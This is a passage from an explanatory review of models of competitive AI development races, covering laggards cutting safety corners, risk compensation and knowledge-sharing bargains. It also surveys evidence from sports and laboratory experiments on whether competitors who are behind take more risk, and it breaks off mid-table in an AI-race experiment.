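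- L is the chance that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster.

A laggard that would otherwise certainly lose can win with probability L − D by acting now, which saves it e. It also causes a disaster with probability D, which costs it an extra 1 − e. Acting is worthwhile when

eL > D.

The laggard therefore has to be both hostile and capable. If it catches up, it no longer needs to take such a large risk, because it can use the level-1 version with a danger of only d. If two states are tied and both wait, each expects to lose half the time, so by the same reasoning, using the safer version is worthwhile when eL > 2d.

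If d is small, D is moderate and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast, the equilibrium takes one of three forms:

- When eL is at most 2d, both states wait until one reaches level 3, and there is no risk.
- When eL is above 2d but below a higher cutoff, the laggard waits while it is behind. If it catches up, both states use the safer version, so the risk is higher when they are level.
- When eL is above the cutoff, the laggard cuts corners, so the risk is lower when they are level.

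If knowledge grows slowly, the cutoff is close to D. A laggard whose version hardly ever works stays below the cutoff, however hostile it is. It gives up on using the technology early but goes on learning, because learning carries no penalty in this model.

The paper maps these outcomes for D = 11%, d = 1% and a 1% chance per period of gaining a level. Solving the model for four cases on that map gives these risks of the race ending in disaster.

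| Enmity | L | Laggard's choice while behind | Risk when one state is behind | Risk when they are level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14% | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14% | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 12% | Waits | 8% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Cuts corners | 41% | 7% |

In the two middle rows, the risk is a fraction of a percentage point higher when the states are level. In the last row, each of the laggard's attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard tries anyway because losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Its technology causes about 90% of the disasters.

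The paper reports similar results when there are more than two states, when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, and when no level of knowledge makes the technology fully safe. When the model has several equilibria, the paper studies the one with the least risk, so states that fail to coordinate on it could face more risk.

A laggard becomes safer as it catches up only because it gains understanding along with capability. A state that caught up by stealing a design might not know how to use it safely, and would have less reason to become more careful.

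### How the laggard's haste affects the leader

A leader facing a reckless laggard has two reasons to hurry. It might lose, and the laggard might cause a disaster that hurts them both. Winning the race prevents both outcomes.

Another of the paper's examples shows how strong this pressure can be. Enmity is only 0.3, but the technology works more often. An attempt ends the race half the time with a level-1 version and 95% of the time with a level-2 version. The safer option has a 5% chance of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance per period of gaining a level.

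Suppose D is 16%. If the laggard waited, the leader would do best to use the safer version, and the race would end in disaster about 9% of the time. But the laggard prefers to act. If the leader stuck to the safer version, the laggard would get to make its own attempt in three periods out of four, and the overall risk would be 19%. The leader does better to use its most capable version, which goes first and leaves the laggard only a 5% chance to act. This triples the danger of the leader's own attempt, which would look reckless if judged alone, but it slightly lowers the overall risk, to 17%.

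### Safer technology, bolder use

The same example shows why making a technology safer can increase the danger. The table gives the risks for a race that begins with one state behind, starting with a very dangerous technology and moving to progressively safer versions of it.

| D | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | If the laggard catches up | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Both use the safer version | 4% |
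| 18% | Safer version | Waits | Both use the most capable version | 9% |
| 16% | Most capable version | Most capable version | Both use the most capable version | 17% |
| 10% | Most capable version | Most capable version | Both use the most capable version | 11% |

States change their behavior when D falls below about 20% and again when it falls below about 17%. At each threshold, a version that had been too dangerous to use becomes worth using. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are using their most capable versions, they cannot become any bolder, so further cuts in D reduce the risk. But cutting D to just above 5%, the lowest value the example allows, still leaves the risk at about 5%, which is higher than it was at the start.

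Safety research therefore helps most reliably when states are already reckless. Higher enmity makes states use dangerous versions sooner, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the risk between bitter rivals than between mild ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share small safety advances until they have a large one. It also suggests making less powerful versions safer, since states might then use those instead.

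Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool for exploring a related model, considers it highly unlikely that safety work would increase overall risk. The group compares risk compensation to seatbelts, where bolder behavior usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition makes risk compensation stronger, because a company can use the extra safety to outdo its rivals. But in the group's model, overall risk rises only under restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement works and how performance determines the winner.

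### How luck gives the laggard's choices weight

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state can win while it is behind because every attempt has some chance of success. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck matters more when decisiveness, m, is low. If p is the leader's chance of winning, the equilibrium safety levels, with a maximum of 1, are:

leader's safety = 1/(m(1 − p)) + (1 − e) × laggard's safety

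laggard's safety = 1/(mp) + (1 − e) × leader's safety

A small m makes both states more careful, but it also lets the less careful laggard win more often. The table shows the overall risk of disaster when enmity is 1.

| Decisiveness | Rivals level | Capability gap of 0.2 | Capability gap of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 76% | 35% |
| Unlimited (no luck) | 100% | 80% | 20% |

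More decisive races are usually more dangerous, but in the last column, where the gap is 0.8, removing luck altogether lowers the risk from 35% to 20% because the reckless laggard can no longer win. The laggard's system causes about a third of the disasters at a decisiveness of 10, almost three-quarters at 4 and all of them at 2. At 2, the leader already takes every precaution, so it cannot reduce the risk any further by being more careful.

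Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as research matures and people learn what success requires, as they did in the atomic bomb project. If so, the laggard's recklessness causes a larger share of the danger early in a race, and competition between close rivals causes more of it near the end.

### What rivals know about each other

The table assumes that both states know each other's capabilities. When a race is fairly decisive, this knowledge makes distant rivals safer and close ones more dangerous. At a decisiveness of 10, the risk is 35% for rivals 0.8 apart and 80% for rivals who are level. If both states keep their capabilities secret, they cannot adjust to the gap.

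Whether openness reduces the risk on average depends on decisiveness. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Luck, which matters more when decisiveness is low, weakens the temptation to cut corners most between close rivals, who are the main source of danger when capabilities are public.

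In the model, a laggard that learns it is far behind may become more or less careful, depending on enmity. At a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.4 when neither is ahead, while a laggard that is 0.8 behind chooses 0.6. The laggard expects to lose to a careful leader, which is not too bad for it, so it has less reason to risk a disaster. If enmity is 1 instead, each state chooses 0.2 when neither is ahead, and the laggard chooses 0.12. It gains nothing from its rival's safe success, so it cuts its precautions.

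### When the loser's precautions also count

Both states may run dangerous tests before either wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by treating overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. Only the winner can cause a disaster when γ is 1, and the two levels count equally when γ is ½.

Risk rises as the loser's share grows. If neither state knows any capabilities, each multiplies its safety level by

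1 − e(1 − γ),

compared with a race in which only the winner matters (unless it was already taking every precaution). With enmity at 0.9 and equal weights, safety levels fall by 45%. A state's precautions now do some of their good in races that it loses, when most of the benefit goes to its rival. It therefore has less reason to pay for them, as with any public good.

If states know their capabilities, the loser is likely to be the weaker and less careful state, so giving its choices more weight adds to the danger. A safety rule that covers only the likely winner would miss this danger and leave the winner exposed to risks it could not control.

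### Trading knowledge for restraint

Leaders sometimes give rivals safety technology without asking for anything in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. By contrast, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the laggard gives something up.

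In their model, two states do research that produces useful everyday AI and may eventually lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes failures that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the laggard keeps improving but the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

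If the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard stops competing, the leader is guaranteed to win, the laggard gains knowledge, and both suffer fewer failures. But in one of Stafford and Trager's examples, this deal holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind has too good a chance of winning to stop, and when the gap is three or more, the leader feels too secure to share.

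Lower stakes can make this deal impossible. If losing the race is a quarter as bad for the laggard as in that example, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader wouldn't offer it, because losing is also less bad for the leader. The range of gaps at which a deal works also depends on how useful everyday AI is. If everyday AI brings little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind stops its research without any deal. If it brings too much, neither side will hold back at any gap.

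Paying the laggard to stop racing may fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. If the leader only pays, it keeps pulling ahead and eventually has no reason to continue paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race.

Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, because cheating costs money and a failure would expose it. In other cases, the temptation to cheat prevents a deal.

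Their main historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. The superpowers made this concession after non-nuclear states, several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But security guarantees also helped, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue a bomb. The treaty shows that states will sign this kind of bargain, but it is weaker evidence that sharing technology restrained them.

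Gan calculates that if every AI laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader gives up less and keeps its lead.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, other countries might also make the world safer by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. The paper cautions against treating this as a general rule and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), however, concludes that when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring developers closer together encourage them to cut corners.

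### Why the models disagree

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, the laggard's system can cause harm only if it wins or takes the lead. If the laggard can also cause a catastrophe while still behind, caution by the leader can backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a laggard six months behind and still racing. In its calibration, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that one happens somewhere in the world.

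A laggard may remain dangerous even after it loses. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of a real race might go on to build its own superintelligent AI, although their model ends when one state succeeds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also assumes that victory ends the danger, which is part of its leader's reason to hurry. If the laggard could continue developing AI after losing, the leader would take the extra risk without removing the threat.

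Luck matters for a similar reason, because a reckless laggard sometimes wins by luck, and no precaution by the leader can rule that out. The role of luck in AI development is hard to estimate, because a developer that comes from behind may have been lucky or may have been better than outsiders realized.

The models also differ in how bad losing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower still has an income to lose. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, losing the race can be almost as bad as a disaster, and a capable laggard cuts corners when it is. A company that can still sell the second-best AI model probably has less reason to cut corners than a government that expects its rival to use the technology against it.

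## Whether athletes take more risk when behind

Sport provides evidence on whether competitors who are behind act as models predict. Everyone can see who is ahead and by how much, the rules fix the prizes and the end of the contest in advance, and in a few sports competitors must declare their plans before carrying them out. The stakes are also real, since countries reward medal-winning weightlifters with money or civil service jobs, and winning a two-game tie in a European soccer competition is often worth more than €3 million to a club.

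### Weightlifters and their announced weights

Genakos and Pagliero collected data on 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at the snatch, in which the bar goes overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, in which it stops at the shoulders on the way. The best lift of each kind counts towards the final score.

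In weightlifting, the weight an athlete announces before each attempt measures risk, because a heavier lift adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Athletes complete only 57% of their second snatches and 40% of their third.

Leaders are usually stronger than laggards, so they announce heavier weights whatever their attitude to risk. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compared each athlete with the same athlete at other moments of the same competition. They could do this because an athlete's best and worst interim ranks within one competition are, on average, about six places apart. They also controlled for the previous weight and whether that lift succeeded, because athletes may not lower the weight and must add at least 1 kg after a success.

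The table shows how much more an athlete announced at various ranks than when in first place.

| Interim rank | Extra weight announced |
| --- | --- |
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

These figures probably understate the effect. Good or bad luck on one attempt changes an athlete's rank and also influences the weights that follow, which distorts a comparison across only a few attempts. Genakos and Pagliero therefore looked at changes from one attempt to the next and predicted each change in rank from the athlete's earlier position, which the latest luck could not have affected. The effect still peaked at sixth place, but the peak doubled to at least 1.8 kg, half the usual increase between attempts.

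So risk-taking follows an inverted U. It rises from first place to sixth, then falls until athletes are about as cautious as the leader again, somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place depending on the method. Even at the peak the added risk is modest, since an extra 1.8 kg lowers an athlete's chance of completing the lift by only about two percentage points.

The rising part of the curve fits the view that laggards gamble and leaders play safe. The two biggest steps between neighboring ranks also support it. The largest is between first and second, where the leader can only lose by a change in rank, and the next largest is between third and fourth, just outside the medals. Athletes therefore seem to respond to where the prizes stop as well as to the number of people ahead of them.

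The falling part of the curve fits the idea that athletes are less drawn to a risky attempt when even success would leave the prize out of reach. An athlete in tenth place who completes a lift gains fewer than two places on average. The curve offers little support for last-place aversion, at least as the main motive in this sport, because athletes low in the ranking took no more risk than the leader.

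Risk-taking depended on the gaps between competitors as well as on rank. Athletes announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival ahead was far away and the one behind was close. They also generally took more risk when many competitors had similar scores.

### Leaders who miss

Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes lift worse near the top of the ranking. An athlete attempting the same announced weight was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first.

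Tiredness does not explain the difference, which remained after Genakos and Pagliero allowed for the total weight an athlete had already attempted. A lack of motivation also seems unlikely, since the leaders are the ones competing for medals. Genakos and Pagliero think that pressure is the best explanation. Athletes who competed in both the European Championships and the more prestigious Olympics or World Championships in the same year had a success rate about 9 percentage points lower at the more prestigious event. Close competition lowered the success rate by about 14 points.

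This finding makes leaders' caution harder to interpret. A coach who expects an athlete to be nervous in first place might choose a lighter weight for that reason, rather than to protect the lead. The finding also undermines the idea that athletes far down the ranking had given up, because they completed more of their lifts than expected from the weights they announced.

Leaders chose lighter weights but missed more often than expected, so someone who saw only the results might have wrongly concluded that they were attempting too much. Accident rates in an industry could mislead in the same way, because a high rate may come from poor execution under pressure or from a decision to accept more danger.

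### The rival above and the rival below

An athlete in fourth place may be chasing third or holding off fifth, and rank alone does not show which. In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) separated these two situations using about 246,500 entries in amateur bench press competitions. Lifters have three attempts each and must usually declare the weight for their next attempt within a minute of finishing the last. The rival just below may already have declared a weight by then, but the outcome of that lift is still unknown.

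Nishihata and Otani measured pressure from below as the weight the next-ranked rival had declared, minus the lifter's best lift so far. For pressure from above, they used a prediction of what the rival just ahead would attempt. They then looked at how far the lifter's next weight exceeded the lifter's personal best.

| Source of pressure | Extra weight per kilogram of pressure, second attempt | Third attempt |
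| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival above | 0.45 kg | 0.41 kg |
| Rival below | 0.11 kg | 0.06 kg |

Lifters reacted in the same direction to both rivals, but at least four times as strongly to the one they were chasing. The reaction to the rival below makes sense even for someone who only wants to keep their place. Suppose that rival has declared a weight above your best and has a 50% chance of lifting it. If you attempt something lighter, you lose your place half the time. If you attempt slightly more than your rival and have a 60% chance of success, you lose it only when you fail and your rival succeeds, which happens 20% of the time. The heavier attempt therefore protects your rank better, much as a leader in a sailing race protects its lead by copying the boat behind.

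The pressure also affected whether lifts succeeded. On the third attempt, lifters who would lose their place if they failed were about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed, while those trying to overtake someone were about 3 points less likely. The second result resembles the trouble Olympic weightlifters have near the top. In both cases, people perform worse when success would bring the greatest reward.

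These competitions offer no prize money, so lifters evidently add weight to the bar to improve their rank. That supports the view that rank matters for its own sake, although a title is also a kind of prize. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their size. For newcomers without a personal best, Nishihata and Otani used the first lift of the day instead. A poor first lift then increases both the measured pressure and the apparent boldness of the next attempt, even for a lifter who ignores everyone else.

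### A gamble that coaches put off

Ice hockey teams that are behind can take too little risk. Their coaches tend to replace the goalkeeper with a sixth attacker several minutes later than they should. At the scoring rates from Asness and Brown, if a team is one goal down with 4 minutes 20 seconds left and keeps its goalkeeper until the end, each team has about a 14% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out. If the losing team removes its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to about 26% and its opponent's to about 56%.

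Asness and Brown found the best moment to take the goalkeeper off by working backwards in steps of ten seconds. With ten seconds left, conceding does no harm, so the goalkeeper should be off the ice. Ten seconds earlier, conceding does slight harm, because falling two goals behind wastes the little time left. They repeated the comparison for each earlier step and found that, for a team one goal down, the harm outweighs the benefit until 6 minutes 10 seconds remain. A team two goals down should act much sooner, with 13 minutes left, and put the goalkeeper back if it scores. A team three goals down should act before the end of the second of the three periods.

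Removing the goalkeeper at the best time, rather than never, gains a team about four league points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, four more points could have put either of two teams into the playoffs.

The scoring rates come from games in which coaches chose the moment, and they may have chosen good ones, such as when their team had the puck near the opponent's goal. A team that acted earlier and less selectively might score less often. However, Asness and Brown calculate that even if the six attackers scored 25% less often, the best time would still be about four minutes before the end. Their scoring rate would have to fall by 60% before waiting until the last minute made sense. Earlier studies, some of which used data from higher-scoring decades, mostly recommended acting later than Asness and Brown do, but they all concluded that coaches wait too long.

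Asness and Brown suggest that coaches are protecting their reputations. A coach who removes the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism. One who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that the team played hard and was unlucky. People notice a harmful action more readily than a harmful failure to act, especially when the action is unusual. (Asness and Brown also speculate that coaches may not want to spoil the entertainment by letting a close game get out of hand early.)

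Weightlifting coaches usually choose their athletes' weights, yet they do raise them when the athlete is behind, perhaps because a heavy final attempt is normal in weightlifting and nobody blames the coach when it fails. If so, how much a competitor who is behind gambles depends partly on what its peers consider normal. Hockey teams still fit the basic pattern, since they remove the goalkeeper when they are behind and not when they are ahead, but having a good reason to gamble evidently doesn't ensure that people do it at the right time.

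### Soccer ties played over two games

Some sports data show almost no sign of competitors taking more risk when behind. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) covers 573 ties in European club soccer between 1955 and 2009. In each tie, two teams play each other twice, once at each team's ground, and the total score decides who goes through. A random draw decides which team plays at home first. The home side wins 53% of first games and the visitors 21%, so chance largely determines which team is behind before the second game.

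If teams that are behind take more risks because they have nothing to lose, the second game of a two-game knockout round should have fewer draws and more goals. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found that wins, draws and losses were distributed similarly in both games. Second games had slightly more goals, an average of 2.70 against 2.48, but the number of goals was unrelated to how far behind a team was after the first game. The increase is therefore hard to attribute to teams that were behind. The team with the second home game advanced 51.8% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from half.

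Their explanation is that the two teams' risks are linked, because when one side pushes its defenders forward, both sides become more likely to score. If so, the leader may do best to match the trailing team's approach. The team that plays at home first may also take more risk from the beginning because it expects its opponent to do so later. Both teams would then take about the same risk in both games.

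The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach observed scores, not tactics. If the losing team attacks more while the leading team defends more, the number of goals may hardly change. They also mainly tested whether goals increase steadily with the size of the deficit. If teams one goal behind gamble and teams four behind give up, as the weightlifting results might suggest, that test could miss both responses.

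Evidence on tactics, however, suggests that soccer teams do take more risks within a game when they are behind. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach cite a 2005 study of the German league by the economists Christian Grund and Oliver Gürtler, in which coaches of losing teams tended to replace defensive players with attacking ones. The change did not improve their results, so such risk-taking may have little visible effect on scores.

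### Trailing at half-time

*Can Losing Lead to Winning?* (Berger and Pope, 2009) is often taken as evidence that being behind changes how people compete. It analyzed more than 18,000 professional and 45,000 college basketball games and reported that teams slightly behind at half-time won more often than teams slightly ahead, by about 6 percentage points in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 2 in college games.

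They attributed this to effort, on the theory that a team treats its opponent's score as a goal and works harder when it is narrowly behind. Extra variance never lifts an underdog's chance of winning above 50%, so taking more risks could not produce the result without better play.

*Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) tests the claim on 185,268 matches in four sports. A team's chance of winning normally rises smoothly with its half-time score. The paper looks for a sudden break in that pattern where the scores are level, because teams slightly ahead and slightly behind should be almost equally good. The table shows how much being slightly behind changed the chance of winning.

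| Matches | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBA, 1993–2009 (the original period) | +8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| NBA, other seasons from 1987 to 2018 | +0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, 1999–2009 (the original sample) | +2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
| College basketball, 2009–2020 | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| Women's NBA | +6.0 | −8.4 to 20.4 |
| Australian football | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
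| American football | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | +3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches | +1.2 | −0.8 to 3.3 |
| All matches outside the two original samples | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

Only the NBA games from the original period show a clear effect. Several of the separate samples are too small to rule out an advantage of 6 points, but the combined sample of new matches is large enough. If the true average effect were that large, Klein Teeselink and colleagues would have had a better than 99% chance of detecting it.

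The dispute has continued. Pipke's *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning* examines 546,628 professional games and finds the advantage in American basketball of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in leagues outside the United States long after the original study. The advantage weakened in the modern NBA at the same time as leading teams changed their strategies, and Pipke argues that those teams had learned to counter their opponents' extra motivation.

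That is possible, and it would mean that a leader's response can hide a laggard's. But the effect appears in only some leagues and decades, so it is a poor basis for predictions about a new kind of contest. The studies also compare teams that are almost level, so they don't show how a competitor behaves when it is far behind.

### From a missed lift to a skipped test

In all these sports, the rules limit how much an athlete can lose from a failed gamble. A weightlifter who misses, for example, keeps the best earlier lift. Athletes who gamble under those conditions show that they will give up some reliability for a chance of a better rank, but not what they would do if a failure could kill bystanders or leave them much worse off than losing would. A developer that skips a safety test may face both possibilities.

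The fear of blame that can make a hockey coach wait too long to remove the goalkeeper could make a developer quick to shorten a test. Removing a goalkeeper is unusual, and everyone sees the decision and its result within minutes. A developer usually shortens a test quietly, and outsiders may never learn of it unless something goes wrong. If rival firms have shortened their tests too, a manager can also defend the decision as normal practice.

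Some of the findings probably depend less on who bears the harm. Weightlifters responded most to their nearest rivals and to the cutoff for a medal, and amateur bench pressers took more risk when a lower-ranked rival threatened their place. A developer's position relative to its closest competitors, and to what it considers a winning place, may therefore predict its behavior better than its distance from the overall leader. In technology, though, competitors may disagree about which places count as winning.

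Overtaking in motor racing is closer to a safety decision, because a driver who forces a way past can injure other people, though the other drivers have agreed to race.

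## Whether being behind causes risk-taking in laboratory races

Studies of sport need careful statistics to separate the effects of an athlete's position and ability. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give one player a lead and set the odds of every choice. The experimenter can then calculate what a player who only wants to win should do and compare that with what people choose.

### One choice with a head start

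Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied one of the simplest contests of this kind, in which two players choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one, and one of them may already have a lead. The two players' results from the risky strategy can be correlated to any degree, from not at all to perfectly. The best choices depend heavily on this correlation and on the size of the lead.

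An upset is more likely when the gap between the players varies more. Suppose the safe strategy adds a fixed number of points, and the risky one adds the same number on average but varies. The leader is certain to win if both play safe, so a laggard who expects a cautious leader should gamble. If the correlation between the two players' gambles is below 0.5, the gap varies more when both gamble than when only one does, so the leader should play safe. Above 0.5, the gap varies less when both gamble, so the leader wants to copy the laggard while the laggard wants to do the opposite of the leader, as in the game of matching pennies.

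If the correlation is above 0.5, both players should gamble equally often. If the spread is twice the lead and the correlation is 0.8, each should gamble 77% of the time. If the correlation is 1, each should gamble half the time, however large the lead. A researcher who counted gambles in such a contest would find no difference between leaders and trailing players, even though both were responding to the score.

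The size of the lead matters when the risky and safe strategies have different average results. Suppose the two players' gambles are unrelated, and each adds an average of one point more than playing safe. The laggard should gamble, and so should the leader unless it is ahead by more than about 3.4 points.

Participants' choices mostly fitted Nieken and Sliwka's predictions. This is good evidence that position can affect risk-taking, because the lead exists before anyone takes a risk, so earlier risk-taking cannot have caused it. But a contest with a single choice leaves out much of what happens in a race, where players can fall further behind, recover and react to each other.

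### A race of 24 rounds

Lee (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback*, tested a longer contest. In each of 24 rounds, players saw the current score, chose how the round would be scored, and then played matching pennies three times. The safe scheme gave one point for each win, while the long shot gave nine points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise. For a player who wins half the time, the safe scheme averages 1.5 points per round and the long shot about 1.1, with roughly twelve times the variance. Only the player with more points at the end won the prize.

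A player who is four points behind before the last round cannot catch up with the safe scheme, which gives at most three points, but has a 12.5% chance with the long shot. Lee worked backwards from the last round to calculate the best choice for every score in every round. Players should start with the safe scheme and keep to it if they are only one or two points behind. Anyone further behind should switch to the long shot as the end approaches.

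Players made the theoretically best choice 78% of the time, and 95% of the time when that choice was the safe scheme. When the long shot was the best choice in theory for laggards, they took it 74% of the time, or 81% when it was best whatever the opponent did. These figures allow for differences in ability, gender and attitude to risk.

Players followed the theory less closely when they were ahead. A leader who is five points short of a certain victory, for example, can reach it in one round only by taking the long shot, and the theory sometimes recommends doing so. Players mostly missed these opportunities. They seem to have understood that someone who is behind should gamble, but not that a leader sometimes should, so laggards took more risks relative to leaders than the theory predicts.

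Laggards also usually took the long shot when they could no longer win and both schemes were equally good. Lee suggests they cared about the final margin as well as the prize. People who dislike a low rank for its own sake might behave similarly, as in the lottery experiment on last place.

Scores in this race depended largely on luck, since players won about half their games of matching pennies. But they were not completely random, because taking several long shots earlier in the race would on average have put a player behind.

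The players also could not give up, because they chose only how to score. By contrast, players in a laboratory tournament with two periods and a single prize chose how much effort to make. Laggards made less effort in the second period than leaders who had made the same effort in the first. About a quarter of the laggards chose the minimum effort, and most of them were far behind. Almost as many chose the maximum, and most of them were close to the leader.

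### Too cautious in one game, too bold in another

People in laboratory races also make mistakes that have little to do with being ahead or behind. In three experiments with a "jeopardy race game", players repeatedly chose whether to hold or roll. Holding kept what they had gained during their turn but passed the turn to their rival. Rolling could gain them more but risked a temporary setback. Players held more often than they should have in equilibrium.

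In a simple dice game, rolling a one wipes out the points from your current turn, while any other number adds to them. Rolling again raises your average score as long as you have fewer than 20 points at risk, and it can make sense to continue beyond that if you are far behind. Always stopping at 10 points therefore lowers a player's average score as well as the variance.

Contestants were much less overcautious when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep rolling. They may have seen that a long run of rolls was worthwhile but lost their nerve when each new roll threatened what they had just gained. Hockey coaches, who wait too long to remove the goalkeeper, might also do better if they decided before the game when to do it.

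In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) found the opposite mistake, betting too much, among 192 Norwegian students. Each player began every round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. Whoever had the most units after the lottery won a cash prize, so the best plan was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a player who bets nothing while the other three bet has a 51% chance of winning the round, which is the chance that all three lose. A player who bets everything has only a 20% chance of finishing with any units.

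Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 18 units with two players and 37 with four. When groups of four also learned the previous winner's total, the average rose to just over 50. Around 90% of these students bet something in the first round. The higher the previous winner's total, the more the others bet next.

Everyone in this experiment started each round with the same amount, so nobody was behind. Having more rivals and hearing about a rival's success still led people to gamble against their own interests. If laggards in a real race hear about more successful gambles than leaders do, they might take more risk for that reason alone.

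### Speed that leads to mistakes

In those games, the gamble was a bet or a choice of scoring scheme. Gürtler and colleagues consider actions that improve performance immediately but may cause a large loss later. One of their examples is a lawyer who works 80 to 100 hours a week to outshine colleagues and, exhausted, emails a client's secrets to the wrong person. Their evidence comes from professional biathletes rather than a laboratory, but the choice they study is more like cutting safety than most laboratory gambles are.

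In the model, a faster pace raises only the variance of a competitor's score, and departing from their preferred pace reduces their payoff. Competitors who are behind always go faster than they prefer, while leaders may or may not. Both take more risk when they are closer together or when the field is larger, because a careful competitor in a crowded race will probably lose to a rival who is fast and lucky.

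The biathlon data fit the model's prediction about close rivals. Gürtler and colleagues measured how fast athletes skied just before the last of four rounds of shooting. Athletes skied faster when more rivals were within a few seconds of them, and when the nearest rivals ahead and behind were closer. Athletes who said in a survey that they liked risk more also took more of it, but this did not explain the effect of close rivals.

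### An experiment framed as an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed the game that comes closest to the question about AI developers. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, an Unsafe choice moved a player half a step further than a Safe one and earned 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

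The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A setback could hit only a winner or tied player, and it wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. It was more likely the more often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Their choices in a separate task, in which each person picked one of six coin-toss gambles, did not predict who would play Unsafe.

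The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly higher in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that allows for the players' backgrounds and for partners influencing each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For instance, South Africans made up 69% of players in the version with a 10% maximum but only 23% in the one with a 60% maximum.

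With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the two most detailed versions of the main analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is about 0.6, which means the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when that move was Unsafe. People who began with an Unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

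The effect of position was more complicated. The table converts the coefficients from the most detailed analysis into probabilities of choosing Unsafe. These are for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with a rival after both had played Safe.

| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
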